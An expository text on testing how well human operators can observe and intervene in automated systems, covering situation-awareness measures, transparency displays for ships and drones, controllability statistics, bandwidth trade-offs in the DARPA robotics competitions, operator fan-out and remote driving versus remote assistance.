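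The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids this problem by asking questions while the task continues and the displays stay visible. The tester measures how long the operator takes to answer. But answering is an extra task, and a question about the battery may draw the operator's attention to a reading they would otherwise have missed. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compares the two methods on their sensitivity, their ability to predict performance and their methodological problems. Testers can check whether freezes disturb their own experiment by running the same scenario with and without them and comparing the operators' task performance.

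It is easier to ask operators to rate their own awareness, as the established technique SART does. But operators who have missed a fault don't know they missed it, so they may rate themselves highly. Salmon's *Situation awareness measurement* reviews SART and SAGAT for use in military command and control, and concludes that no valid and reliable technique designed for that setting exists yet.

Festa and colleagues looked for physical signs of awareness that could be measured without interrupting people. They recorded the brain's electrical activity in 29 people and used light to track blood oxygen in the brains of 24; 18 people had both measurements. Even if such signals reliably showed a drop in awareness, a designer would probably still need to ask the operator questions to find out which reading they had missed.

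SAGAT remains useful where freezes are possible. Bury and colleagues tested several techniques over 18 months on cadets and junior officers in the ship simulators at Liverpool John Moores University, and found SAGAT the most effective.

### Displays for supervised ships

Researchers have used these methods to test whether operators benefit from display transparency, meaning that the display shows an automated system's reasoning and plans as well as its current state. Much of the recent work concerns ships that avoid collisions automatically while a navigator supervises.

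For the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, Koen van de Merwe first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what they need to know, then held workshops with five navigators to design layers of information that showed how the system had reached its decision.

In one experiment, 34 navigators supervised simulated encounters with other ships. The amount of reasoning displayed to them affected their situation awareness and task performance, but not their mental workload.

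Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) used SAGAT to test a similar set of layers on nautical students and licensed navigators in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*. The layers were labels, diagrams and simulations that showed different aspects of what the system was doing. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next. But the layers did not improve every level of awareness, and participants tended to become passive in their decisions.

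That passivity might not lower a SAGAT score. A navigator may correctly predict that the ship will turn to starboard in one minute without asking whether it should. A test of awareness therefore needs to include some bad plans and questions about whether each plan is acceptable.

### Catching wrong advice

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 students to choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. The students had to weigh travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. A program recommended one of the vehicles, but its recommendation was wrong 25% of the time.

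In half of the missions, the display showed only how much weight the program gave to each factor. In the other half, it also showed the program's scores for both vehicles and the conditions it had accounted for, such as rain. The fuller display made errors visible. If rain lay on a vehicle's path but no rain symbol appeared above its score, the program had not accounted for it.

With the fuller display, students accepted correct advice more often, reached correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice. Suppose a student with the basic display accepts 60 of 75 correct recommendations and rejects 15 of 25 wrong ones, making 75 good decisions out of 100. If the student accepts 66 correct recommendations with the fuller display but still rejects only 15 wrong ones, the total rises to 81 even though the student catches no more errors.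 Rejecting wrong advice matters most for someone whose job is to stop a machine from doing harm.

About half of the students also saw how confident the program was in each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant a 90% chance of being right, and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. This information had no overall benefit. When the program was only somewhat confident, students rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its correct advice.

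Tatasciore and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, and their students had no other task to distract them. However, their results are consistent with earlier work on the same kind of task. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, operators worked through eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. Tatasciore and colleagues cite it among the studies in which transparency made people's use of the advice more accurate without slowing them down or adding to their workload.

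The benefit of transparency may not extend to machines that act by default. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on nuclear plant control. Transparency helped in the first two, where the automation ran individual components, but not in the third, where the automation took over whole procedures and had its own displays. Supervising a drone or a software agent is closer to the third case. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviewed 17 studies and found an overall benefit that varied with the task and the kind of agent.

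An operator who understands the situation better won't necessarily perform better. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance. Testers therefore have to measure directly whether operators can intervene.

### Controllability classes for cars

Car makers have a standard way to rate intervention. ISO 26262 sorts hazardous events into four classes, according to how many of the people involved can avoid the harm:

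| Class | Description | Share of people who can avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

Engineers combine the controllability class with the severity of the possible harm and the share of driving time in which the event could occur. The result determines how strict the safety requirements are. A fault that few drivers can handle needs stronger technical protection than one that almost all drivers can handle.

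For C2, engineers often rely on a test with 20 drivers. If all 20 avoid the harm, the rule of thumb is that this supports a success rate of at least 85% with 95% confidence. To see why, suppose that the true rate is exactly 85%. The chance that 20 independent drivers all succeed is then

0.85²⁰ = 0.039,

or about 4%. With any lower rate, the chance is smaller still. A perfect result would therefore be surprising unless the true rate were above 85%.

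Supporting a rate of 90% takes 29 successes out of 29 drivers, and supporting 99% takes 299 out of 299. The standard accepts the 20-driver test as evidence for C2, even though 20 successes out of 20 don't support the 90% minimum for that class. If one of the 20 drivers fails, the test supports a rate of only about 78%.

A good design can easily fail the test:

| True success rate | Chance that all 20 drivers succeed |
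|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Even if 95% of drivers can handle a fault, at least one driver will fail in about two out of three tests. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that fewer than 85% of drivers can handle the fault.

### Surprise and long waits

The calculation assumes that the drivers in the test resemble those on the road and are in the same frame of mind. But drivers on a test track expect something to happen, so they are probably watching the road closely with their hands near the wheel, and the fault may come within ten minutes.

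A supervisor of a reliable machine may go months without seeing a fault. If a fault occurs once in every 500 hours of operation, a test with faults at the same rate would need 10,000 hours to observe 20 of them. Testers therefore have to make faults more frequent, and the operators then learn to expect them.

Researchers can reduce participants' expectation of a fault by giving them another reason for the session, such as rating the comfort of the seat, and by staging a single fault late in a long run. Each person can be surprised in this way only once, and repeated results from the same driver are not independent, so testing five drivers with four faults each is not equivalent to testing 20 drivers.

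A test also needs runs in which nothing is wrong. Otherwise, an operator who takes over every time will get a perfect score. Needless interventions can also cause harm, for example if a navigator overrides a good manoeuvre and steers towards another ship.

### Four officers and a proposed manoeuvre

An operator's decision to take over can be hard to interpret, as an experiment on ship collision avoidance shows. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) asked four experienced marine officers to supervise a collision avoidance system. The system proposed a manoeuvre, and the officer could approve it or take control.

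The system gave each possible manoeuvre seven penalty scores, for factors such as collision risk, breaches of the collision rules and departures from the planned course, and proposed the one with the lowest total. The display compared the proposal with the original route and with one alternative. For each comparison, it showed the factor on which the proposal had the greatest advantage, in terms a navigator would use. It might show that the proposed turn would keep the ships further apart.

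All four officers accepted the proposal in both encounters with a single ship. When two ships approached head-on, three of the four declined. In the remaining encounter, also with two ships, one declined.

The three officers wanted to talk to the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that would break one of the collision rules. They had enough information to form this plan, but the system could neither negotiate with other ships nor carry out what they agreed. A better explanation of the system's proposal would not have solved this. From these counts alone, a reader could mistake the problem for a failure to understand the system.

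The officers found the explanations useful overall, but their answers also suggested a higher workload. One paid little attention to the explanations in a simple encounter because the path on the map was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. The experiment did not test this, because the officers watched videos they could pause and rewind, and wrote their decisions on paper. It also did not test whether the officers could steer the ship to safety after taking over.

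Faas and colleagues' drone experiment isolated a different step, the choice of a response. Participants did not have to discover for themselves that they needed to act, so the results do not show whether people would notice the problem during an ordinary flight.

### Noticing multiplied by acting

An intervention succeeds if the operator notices the problem in time and then acts effectively. The probability of success is therefore

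P(success) = P(notices in time) × P(acts effectively, having noticed in time).

If operators notice 90% of faults in time and deal effectively with 80% of the ones they notice, they succeed in 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, or 72%, of cases. If they notice 80% and deal effectively with 90% of those, the result is also 72%. A test that counts only successes cannot distinguish the two, but they call for different repairs:

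| | Notices 90%, acts effectively in 80% | Notices 80%, acts effectively in 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Success now | 72% | 72% |
| Success with perfect noticing | 80% | 90% |
| Success with perfect action | 90% | 80% |

Suppose the target is 85%. In the first case, operators would mishandle a fifth of the faults even with a perfect display, so they need better commands or more training to reach the target. In the second case, no improvement to the commands would be enough on its own.

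To measure observation and intervention separately, testers can ask operators to press a button as soon as they notice a problem, before they try to fix it. If operators press the button in time in 90 of 100 runs and prevent the harm in 72 of those 90, the observation rate is 90% and the intervention rate, given timely observation, is 80%. Pressing the button is an extra task, so testers should check that it does not slow the operators down.

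Testers can also measure action separately by telling operators about the fault and asking them to deal with it. Suppose the harm occurs 10 seconds after a fault begins, and the operator needs 4 seconds to correct it. An operator who notices the fault after 3 seconds has enough time, but one who notices after 8 seconds does not. If testers always announce the fault at the start, every operator gets the full 10 seconds and the measured success rate will be too high. Testers should instead announce the fault when operators would typically have noticed it without help.

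The forecast for a repaired display may also be too optimistic. The faults that operators miss today may be the more confusing ones, or the operators who miss them may be less skilled. If a new display helps operators notice these cases, they may handle fewer than 80% of them well. Testers should measure both factors again after every change.

### Cutting each direction of the link

The button test shows whether the operator notices and acts, but only when the data link works. To find out how much the operator depends on each direction of the link, testers can run the same scenario with the link intact, with only the downlink cut, with only the uplink cut, and with both cut.

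Suppose a delivery drone is approaching its landing site when a crowd gathers there. The drone's own sensors detect the crowd about half of the time, and the drone then diverts by itself. The operator can see the site on video, send the drone to another site, and telephone the staff on the ground. With 100 runs per condition, the results might be:

| Condition | What the operator can still do | Safe landings out of 100 |
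|---|---|---|
| Neither direction cut | See the crowd and divert the drone | 90 |
| Downlink cut | Divert the drone without seeing the site | 60 |
| Uplink cut | See the crowd and telephone the staff | 55 |
| Both cut | Nothing through the link | 50 |

The last row shows the results with the fallback behaviour alone. Compared with that baseline, giving operators commands without a view prevents 10 unsafe landings, and giving them a view without commands prevents 5. Giving them both prevents 40, far more than the 15 these would add up to, because most of the benefit comes from using the view to choose the right command.

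Different results would point to a particular fault. If only 60 landings were safe with the link intact, the same as with the downlink cut, the video would not be helping the operators, and the designers should look at the display. If only 55 were safe with the link intact, the same as with the uplink cut, the operators' commands would not be making landings safer, and the designers should look at the commands.

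Testers should block messages in one direction without warning the operator or saying which direction has failed. They should leave the connection open, because software that detects a closed connection may alert the operator to the fault. If the downlink from the drone is blocked, the last video image may stay on the screen and look current. If the uplink to the drone is blocked, fresh video keeps arriving but commands do not reach the drone. Acknowledgements disappear in both cases, so the operator cannot tell from a missing acknowledgement which direction has failed. The time operators take to identify the failed direction is a useful result.

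The same test works for a software agent. Testers can hold back its activity log, the operator's stop orders, or both while the agent works on copies of real files. For a drone or a car, they can use a simulator, or a test site where a safety pilot has a separate link to the vehicle that stays connected. The order of the conditions should vary between operators so that practice does not consistently favour one condition.

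### Verification under the ISO/IEC specification

In TS 8200, the technical specification on the controllability of AI systems, ISO/IEC ask designers to identify the target states that a system should be able to reach, and to verify and validate the transitions into those states during system testing. For a delivery drone, the target states might include "circling" and "landed at the back-up site".

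A transition can result from a controller's command, the system's own rules or an outside event, so a tester has to establish which one caused it. If a drone lands just after the operator sends "land", but its battery had already fallen to the level that triggers an automatic landing, the test has not shown that the command works.

The specification also covers transitions that fail. The system may return to its original state and try again, which takes time, and some side effects may be irreversible. A test should record the delay and any side effects as well as the final state. An agent that stops on the third attempt has reached its target state, but it may have deleted more files by then.

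ISO/IEC list three ways for a controller to observe a system's state: requesting values from the system, receiving signals from it, and watching its physical behaviour. Comparing the results can reveal a misleading display, such as a panel that reports "landed" while a camera on the ground shows the drone in the air.

The specification's clause on verification and validation treats functional and non-functional testing separately. In software engineering, functional tests generally check whether a function works, and non-functional tests measure how well it works, such as how quickly. The clause also covers retrospective validation, and annexes give examples of how to document the results.

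Testing also has to cover the transfer of control, in which a person or another outside agent takes over the parts of the interface that accept commands. ISO/IEC note that uncertainty can arise on both sides during a transfer. A tester can check whether the machine has accepted its new controller and whether that controller knows it has been accepted.

Because the controller need not be a person, a script could run many of these checks. It could send "land" a thousand times and confirm each landing from the drone's signals. This would be good evidence that the drone reports its state and obeys the command, but the script's timing is programmed in advance. Tests with people are needed to find out whether an operator would notice the need to land.

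## Trading observation against control in operator interfaces

Designers can add to the display if tests show that operators notice too little, or change the commands if operators notice faults but handle them badly. Improving observation can weaken control, and vice versa. For example, more video leaves less room for commands on a shared radio channel, and a fuller display takes longer to read. Similar conflicts arise when designers divide authority between the operator and the machine. Better design removes some of these conflicts, and a few changes improve both observation and control.

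### One channel for images and commands

Suppose a ground robot and its operator take turns on a radio channel that carries 100 kbit/s. A 50-kilobyte image contains 400,000 bits, so it occupies the channel for 4 s. If the operator orders the robot to stop just after an image starts transmitting, the command is delayed by 4 s, and a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 8 m in that time. A coarser 10-kilobyte image would cut the delay to 0.8 s and the distance to 1.6 m, but the operator might no longer recognise obstacles in the robot's path.

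In this design, better observation weakens control only because the robot sends each image in one piece. It could divide the image into 40 packets of 1,250 bytes and listen for commands after each one. A command would then wait at most 0.1 s, during which the robot would travel 20 cm. A 100-byte command would delay the rest of the image by 8 ms, and the short pauses for listening would add to that delay.

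Designers could also reserve 10 kbit/s for commands. This would cut the image rate by a tenth, so an image would take 4.4 s instead of 4 s, but a 100-byte command would take 0.08 s however many images were waiting.

Neither method adds capacity to the channel. Sending one such image every second takes 400 kbit/s, so an operator who needs them that often has to accept smaller or fewer images, even if nobody sends a command.

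### Limited communication in the DARPA competitions

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, held three competitions for disaster-response robots between 2013 and 2015 and restricted communication in all of them. In the first, the Virtual Robotics Challenge, teams controlled a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas, which had to drive a vehicle, walk over rough ground and connect a hose.

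A draft of DARPA's *Virtual Robotics Challenge Rules* (2012) ranked teams first by how much of each task they completed. Ties went to the team that used fewer bits in both directions combined, and then to the faster team. DARPA reasoned that communication is scarce and that low data use can serve as a rough measure of autonomy. DARPA's *VRC Tech Guide* adds that limits on the data rate should keep teams from building control stations that need a constant fast connection.

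Under this scoring, a bit of video counted the same as a bit of a command. The winning team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), reduced its data use differently in each direction. IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017) gives the lowest data rate as 64 bit/s. The team compressed a target position and orientation for a hand or foot to about 64 bits, so it could send about one target per second. Simpler commands needed only one byte, which takes an eighth of a second at that rate.

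Observation took far more data than control. Video at the lowest quality, one small frame per second, used 10 kbit/s. The operator chose the frame rate and resolution to suit the task, with a low frame rate for walking and a higher one for driving. For the laser scanner, the computers at both ends kept copies of the same three-dimensional map, and the robot's side sent only the readings that changed it, so a wall used data only when the scanner first detected it. This reduced the scanner's data to between 10 and 20 kbit/s.

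Johnson and colleagues, who designed IHMC's approach, write that they willingly accepted a bandwidth penalty to keep the operator involved. IHMC scored 52 of 60 points for completed tasks, while the runner-up used less bandwidth and scored 39. The teams differed in many other ways, so the result doesn't prove that the extra communication is why IHMC won. But under the draft rules, it could not have put IHMC behind the runner-up, because data use only broke ties.

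The second competition, the Trials of December 2013, used real robots. The connection alternated between a good state, with 1 Mbit/s and a delay of 100 ms, and a bad one, with 100 kbit/s and a delay that IHMC gives as 1,000 ms and Communications of the ACM as 500 ms. The magazine also quotes DARPA's Gill Pratt as saying that the top half of the teams made substantial progress even in the bad state.

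At the Finals in June 2015, DARPA restricted observation much more than control while the robots were indoors. IWL's *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*, from the company that supplied the equipment for limiting the network, describes two links between each robot and its operators:

- A fast link carried video and three-dimensional scans from the robot at 300 Mbit/s. Indoors, it worked for one second at a time between blackouts of up to about 30 s.
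- A slow link carried 9,600 bit/s, in both directions and without blackouts. The operators sent their commands on it.

The blackouts got shorter during a run and stopped after 45 minutes. Sending a 50-kilobyte image over the slow link would have taken about 42 seconds, so it was quicker to wait for the next burst, which could carry 37.5 megabytes. IWL says DARPA kept the timing of the blackouts secret, but under the rules quoted by IEEE Spectrum, teams would get the schedule a day in advance.

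Some teams had the robot send three complete sets of images and scans every second, so that at least one would fit into each burst. Others sent small test messages to detect when the fast link opened, then used the slow command link to ask the robot for data. Keeping the command link nearly empty improved observation for these teams, because the request had to arrive within the one-second burst. If 1,200 bytes of other messages were already waiting, they would take a full second to send, and the request would arrive too late.

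IWL's staff had the impression that the more successful robots used the least data, which they took as a sign of greater autonomy, but they give no figures. A robot that succeeds quickly needs fewer images and commands, so low data use may be a result of success as well as a cause.

IHMC came second in the Finals, completing all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The day before, its robot had fallen while stepping down from a raised concrete block. The operators already had settings that would have changed the robot's posture for such a step, but did not realise that this step needed them. After a reset they used the settings, and the robot crossed the blocks.

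### Working out what each party must see and direct

IHMC used a method called interdependence analysis to decide which information and commands to provide. Designers divide a task into steps and list what each step requires, such as recognising an object or moving a hand. For each requirement, they judge whether the robot can meet it reliably, unreliably, only in part or not at all. They also judge whether the operator could help, and whether that help would be essential or would only make the robot more reliable or efficient. Then they repeat the analysis with the operator performing the step and the robot helping.

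Designers use this to work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct, the three properties in Coactive Design. The following table gives a simplified version for picking up the hose in the virtual competition, where every message was delayed by at least half a second.

| Step | The robot | The operator | What the interface had to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance while walking | Can do it | Can't help, because of the delay | No commands for balancing |
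| Recognise the hose | Cannot do it | Can do it easily | A view of the hose, and a way to tell the robot where it is |
| Position the hand | Sometimes fails | Sometimes fails | A preview of the arm's movement, and commands to change it |
| Check the grasp | Cannot do it | Can do it with a good view | A view past the hand, and commands to try again |

The analysis showed the team that more control over balance would be useless, because no operator can balance a robot through a half-second delay. The designers therefore worked on a reliable walking program. The operator chose where the robot walked and could move individual footsteps. The display coloured each planned footstep according to its risk, so the operator could change a bad path before the robot took it.

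The analysis also showed where more automation would not be worth the effort. The operator could recognise the hose at a glance, so the team did not write a program to recognise it. Instead, the operator placed a yellow virtual hose over the real one on the screen, and the robot used the virtual hose's position to plan its steps and grasp.

The virtual hose improved both observation and control. If the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose moved away from the real one on the screen, which made the error visible. The operator could correct the error by dragging the virtual hose back. The operator made 34 such corrections in the five hose runs, and Johnson and colleagues think the team could easily have failed the task without them.

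The robot's hand hid the hose from the camera, so the team added a three-dimensional view that the operator could turn to any angle to check a grasp. The operator changed the angle an average of 34 times per run and gave 87% of on-screen commands through this view, so looking and steering took place mostly in the same part of the screen.

The operator moved the robot's arms mainly by dragging a virtual arm, which turned red if the real arm could not reach the chosen position. Dragging accounted for 99% of arm commands, and the operator moved individual joints for the other 1%. Without the joint controls, the team would have failed three of the five runs, but a designer who wanted a simpler screen might have removed them because operators rarely used them.

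### How many vehicles one operator can supervise

Attention can be scarcer than bandwidth, especially for an operator with several vehicles. A common estimate of how many vehicles one person can handle is the *fan-out*:

fan-out = (time a vehicle can be left alone ÷ time it needs from the operator) + 1.

Suppose each drone can fly for 120 s between instructions, and each instruction takes 30 s of the operator's time. While the first drone flies alone, the operator can attend to four others for 30 s each and then return to the first. The fan-out, or number of drones one operator can control, is 120/30 + 1 = 5.

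A richer display that takes an extra 15 s to read raises the time per drone to 45 s and cuts the fan-out to 120/45 + 1, or about 3.7. The operator can therefore handle three drones without making any wait. With four, a full round takes 180 s, so each drone flies unattended for 135 s, which is 15 s over its 120 s limit.

The richer display might still be worth having if it led to better instructions. The operator would spend 45 s on each of the other four drones, so keeping all five would require each instruction to last 180 s instead of 120 s. Instructions might last that long if the operator could see obstacles further ahead and plan around them.

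Designers can also hide the extra detail until the operator asks for it. If the operator needs it on only one visit in five, the average visit lasts 33 s and the fan-out is about 4.6. Vinod and colleagues' method finds the smallest sufficient display, which is a good starting point for what to show on every visit. The risk is that an operator who doesn't know something is wrong won't ask for the detail that would show it.

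Fan-out measures how many vehicles an operator can serve, not how well. Suppose a basic display leads the operator to give a wrong instruction on one visit in five, and the affected drone needs attention again after 30 s. The average time a drone can be left alone falls to 102 s, and the fan-out is 4.4. This is still higher than the other display's 3.7, so a company that looked only at fan-out would prefer the basic display despite the mistakes it causes.

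The formula also assumes that no two drones need help at once. When two do, one has to wait, and an operator with five drones has no spare time to catch up. The estimate is therefore an upper limit, and a sensible number of drones per operator is lower.

### Driving a car remotely or advising it

The amount of help a vehicle needs depends on what the operator is allowed to do. Majstorović and colleagues distinguish remote driving, in which an operator fully controls the vehicle remotely, from remote assistance, in which the vehicle requests help with a particular problem but remains responsible for driving. In remote assistance, staff can see the scene, but they give advice that the vehicle's software then uses.

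Some arrangements give the car more of the work than others:

| Arrangement | What the operator sends | What must still work in the car | What the operator can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Steering, throttle and brake commands | The controls themselves | React faster than the link allows |
| Shared control | The same commands, which the car can override | Detection of obstacles | Drive through an obstacle the car has wrongly detected |
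| Choice of path | A choice among paths the car suggests | Detection, planning and path following | Choose a path the car has not suggested |
| Correction of perception | A mark around an object the car has misjudged | Planning and path following | Choose the path |

In the last arrangement, a car might stop for an empty plastic bag. The operator looks at the video, draws an outline around the bag and marks the area as free. The car then plans its own way forward.

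One safety argument for withholding direct control is the link delay described earlier. Majstorović and colleagues add that remote drivers have a poorer sense of the surroundings because they perceive them only through cameras and other sensors. The car's own software uses sensor data that has not crossed a network, so the car can still brake if a child steps into the road after a remote assistant has approved a path. It can also keep driving if the link fails.

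The argument against interfaces that only let a remote assistant give advice is that the software that has to use the advice may be faulty. Suppose a driverless car has stopped across the entrance to a fire station, and its planner rejects every path because a fire engine is too close. The assistant can see what is wrong and what should happen, but the screen offers no path to choose. Better video would not help, because the assistant needs the power to move the car. Without it, someone has to travel to the station and move the car by hand.

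Delay is also a weaker objection at low speed. With a total delay of 300 ms, a car at 5 km/h travels only 0.4 m before it responds, a tenth of the distance at 50 km/h, so delay alone can hardly justify a ban on remote driving at walking pace. The poorer view is still a problem, because a remote driver may not see someone crouching beside a wheel. Shared control could protect that person if the car detected them, but the same protection could stop the car from leaving the fire station.

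A reasonable compromise is to allow direct control only at walking pace, and only if the car stops by itself when the link fails. The operator should also be able to override a false obstacle after checking the area with more than one camera. At normal traffic speeds, the argument for limiting the operator to advice is much stronger.

Companies also have a financial reason to prefer remote assistance. A remotely driven car needs constant attention, so each operator can handle only one car, a fan-out of 1. If an assisted car can drive for 30 minutes between requests and each request takes 30 seconds, the fan-out is 1,800/30 + 1 = 61. A company may be withholding direct control for safety, as it claims, but the policy also means it needs far fewer operators.

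### When every car asks for help at once

A fan-out of 61 depends on the cars needing help at different times. Suppose a power cut switches off the traffic lights across a city, and within a few minutes all 61 cars stop at junctions and request permission to cross. One assistant who takes 30 s per request needs about half an hour to answer them all. Unless the power returns first, the last car waits that long and may block other traffic. Cars that have crossed one junction may soon stop at the next, which makes the queue longer.

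Each car on its own seems to meet both requirements, because the assistant can see the junction and has a command that would move the car. But the assistant can't look at the junction or send the command for all 61 cars in time, so most of the cars are uncontrollable while they are in the queue.

Direct control would not shorten the queue, because driving a car across a junction takes at least as much attention as approving the crossing. Ten assistants would cut the last car's wait to about three minutes, but the company would have to keep nine extra people available for a rare event.

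The company could also let the cars treat dark traffic lights as stop signs without asking for approval. This would end the requests but also remove the human check on each crossing. Alternatively, an assistant could send one approval to every car in the affected area. The command would take seconds, but nobody would have looked at most of the junctions, and a police officer might be directing traffic at one of them.

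A mixed policy would keep more of the checks. Cars could cross quiet junctions by themselves and ask for help only if they detected a person directing traffic or another unusual feature. If they asked at one junction in ten, the 61 simultaneous requests would fall to about six, and one assistant could answer them in three minutes. The policy relies on the cars recognising unusual junctions, so testers should check for any that the cars treat as ordinary.

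### Automation and recovery from failure

Giving the machine more to do frees the operator's attention but can leave the operator less able to help when the machine fails. In *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation*, Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at recovering from its failures.

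Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the machine fails and how often the operator can rescue those failures. Suppose a machine handles 95 of every 100 situations correctly and the operator rescues 80% of the rest, so one situation in 100 ends badly. A more automated version handles 98 correctly, but the operator is now out of practice and rescues only 40% of the rest. Bad outcomes then rise slightly, to 1.2 in 100. The new version is safer only if the operator can still rescue more than half of its failures.

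A supervisor has less information than someone who steers by hand. Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie point out in *Embodied Supervision* (2024) that people who operate a control know what command they have just given and can feel their hand giving it. Supervisors usually see only the result on a screen. They are also expected to notice faults and take over, although people find it hard to stay vigilant for long.

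IHMC met a version of this problem in the virtual competition. The team recorded the sequence of commands for grasping and lifting the hose and had the robot repeat it. This script saved work, but the robot could not check its own grasp, and during playback the operator had no chance to check it either. After many failures, the team changed the design twice:

| Version of the script | Could the operator see the next action? | Could the operator change it? | Result |
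|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous playback | No | No | Many failures |
| Step-by-step playback with a preview | Yes | No, only abort the script | The team had to record a new script after a failure |
| Preview with editing | Yes | Yes, or repeat or skip it | The operator could correct an action and continue |

The second version let the operator clearly see a mistake coming but gave them no good way to prevent it. The third version added that control and kept the automation. In the competition's five hose runs, the team used an average of ten scripts per run, and half of the scripts ran without intervention. In each run, the operator paused the scripts about nine times to check them and corrected about seven actions. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed, and the team recovered from all eight failures.

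In another example, from the driving task, the car left the road on a sharp turn and the operator needed to reverse it. The automatic method for changing gear failed because the bump had moved the robot out of position. The operator could see what had happened and used another command to put the car into reverse.

The team that designed the interface reported these results itself, and did not give failure rates for the first two versions of the script. Its operators were also unusually well prepared. According to the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, to qualify as the operator for a task, a team member had to complete it many times with a high chance of full marks, and had to qualify again whenever the software changed. The robot could also usually stand still while the operator thought. An operator who took over a fast-moving car after an hour without incident would have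 less practice and much less time to think.

The nuclear-plant experiment with automated procedures showed that a better view of the automation does not always help. IHMC's scripts differed by showing the operator each action in the same form as a command they had given themselves. The operator corrected the automation with the controls they already knew.

### Feeling the automation's commands

Gilbert and colleagues tested a more direct way to give supervisors the information they lose when they stop steering. Ten participants, aged 20 to 26, watched a cursor on a screen as it followed one of three moving targets, switching between them from time to time. They pressed a key to show which target they thought the cursor was following.

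An experimenter played the part of the automation and steered the cursor with a joystick. The farther the joystick was from the centre, the faster the cursor moved. Each participant sat at a second joystick and completed three conditions. In one, a bar connected the two joysticks, and the participant rested a hand on the second one and felt it move. In another, the participant watched it move without touching it. In the third, without the bar, the second joystick stayed still.

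The command can reveal the target because it shows where the cursor is going. Suppose a controller moves the cursor at 4.3 cm/s for every centimetre between the cursor and the target. If the command is 8.6 cm/s to the right, the target is probably about 2 cm to the right of the cursor. In a simulation that included a human reaction delay, using the command this way reduced the typical error in estimating the target's position by about 30%.

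The results with people were less clear:

| Access to the command | Share of time with the correct target selected | Average delay after a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Felt through the joystick | 88.3% | 0.49 s |
| Seen in the joystick's movement | 84.7% | 0.56 s |
| None | 86.6% | 0.61 s |

Participants were significantly more accurate when they felt the command than when they saw it. Gilbert and colleagues report no significant difference between feeling the command and having no access to it, so the experiment does not show that the moving joystick is better than an ordinary screen. Watching the joystick may even have distracted participants, who said they either ignored it or found that it drew their attention away from the task.

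The comparison may have been biased against the moving joystick. The experimenter followed the targets less accurately when the bar was attached, partly because of the bar's weight and the participant's hand, and this made the correct target harder to identify. Gilbert and colleagues plan to replace the experimenter with a motor, which should remove most of this difference.

In principle, the participants could have worked out the command from the screen alone, since the joystick set the cursor's speed. The moving joystick gave them the same information in a form that needed less reasoning and did not require them to look away from the screen. They had also practised steering the cursor themselves, so the movements may have been familiar.

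The participants could not intervene, so the experiment measured only observation. Control could improve as well if the supervisor were able to push back. In haptic shared control, a driver feels the automation's force on the steering wheel and can add to it or resist it. The same wheel lets the driver feel where the automation is steering and change its course, and the driver's hands are already in place if they need to take over.

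An interface that lets operators feel a vehicle's commands suits a person who supervises one vehicle. Someone supervising five drones could feel only one drone's commands at a time and would still need a screen to choose which drone.
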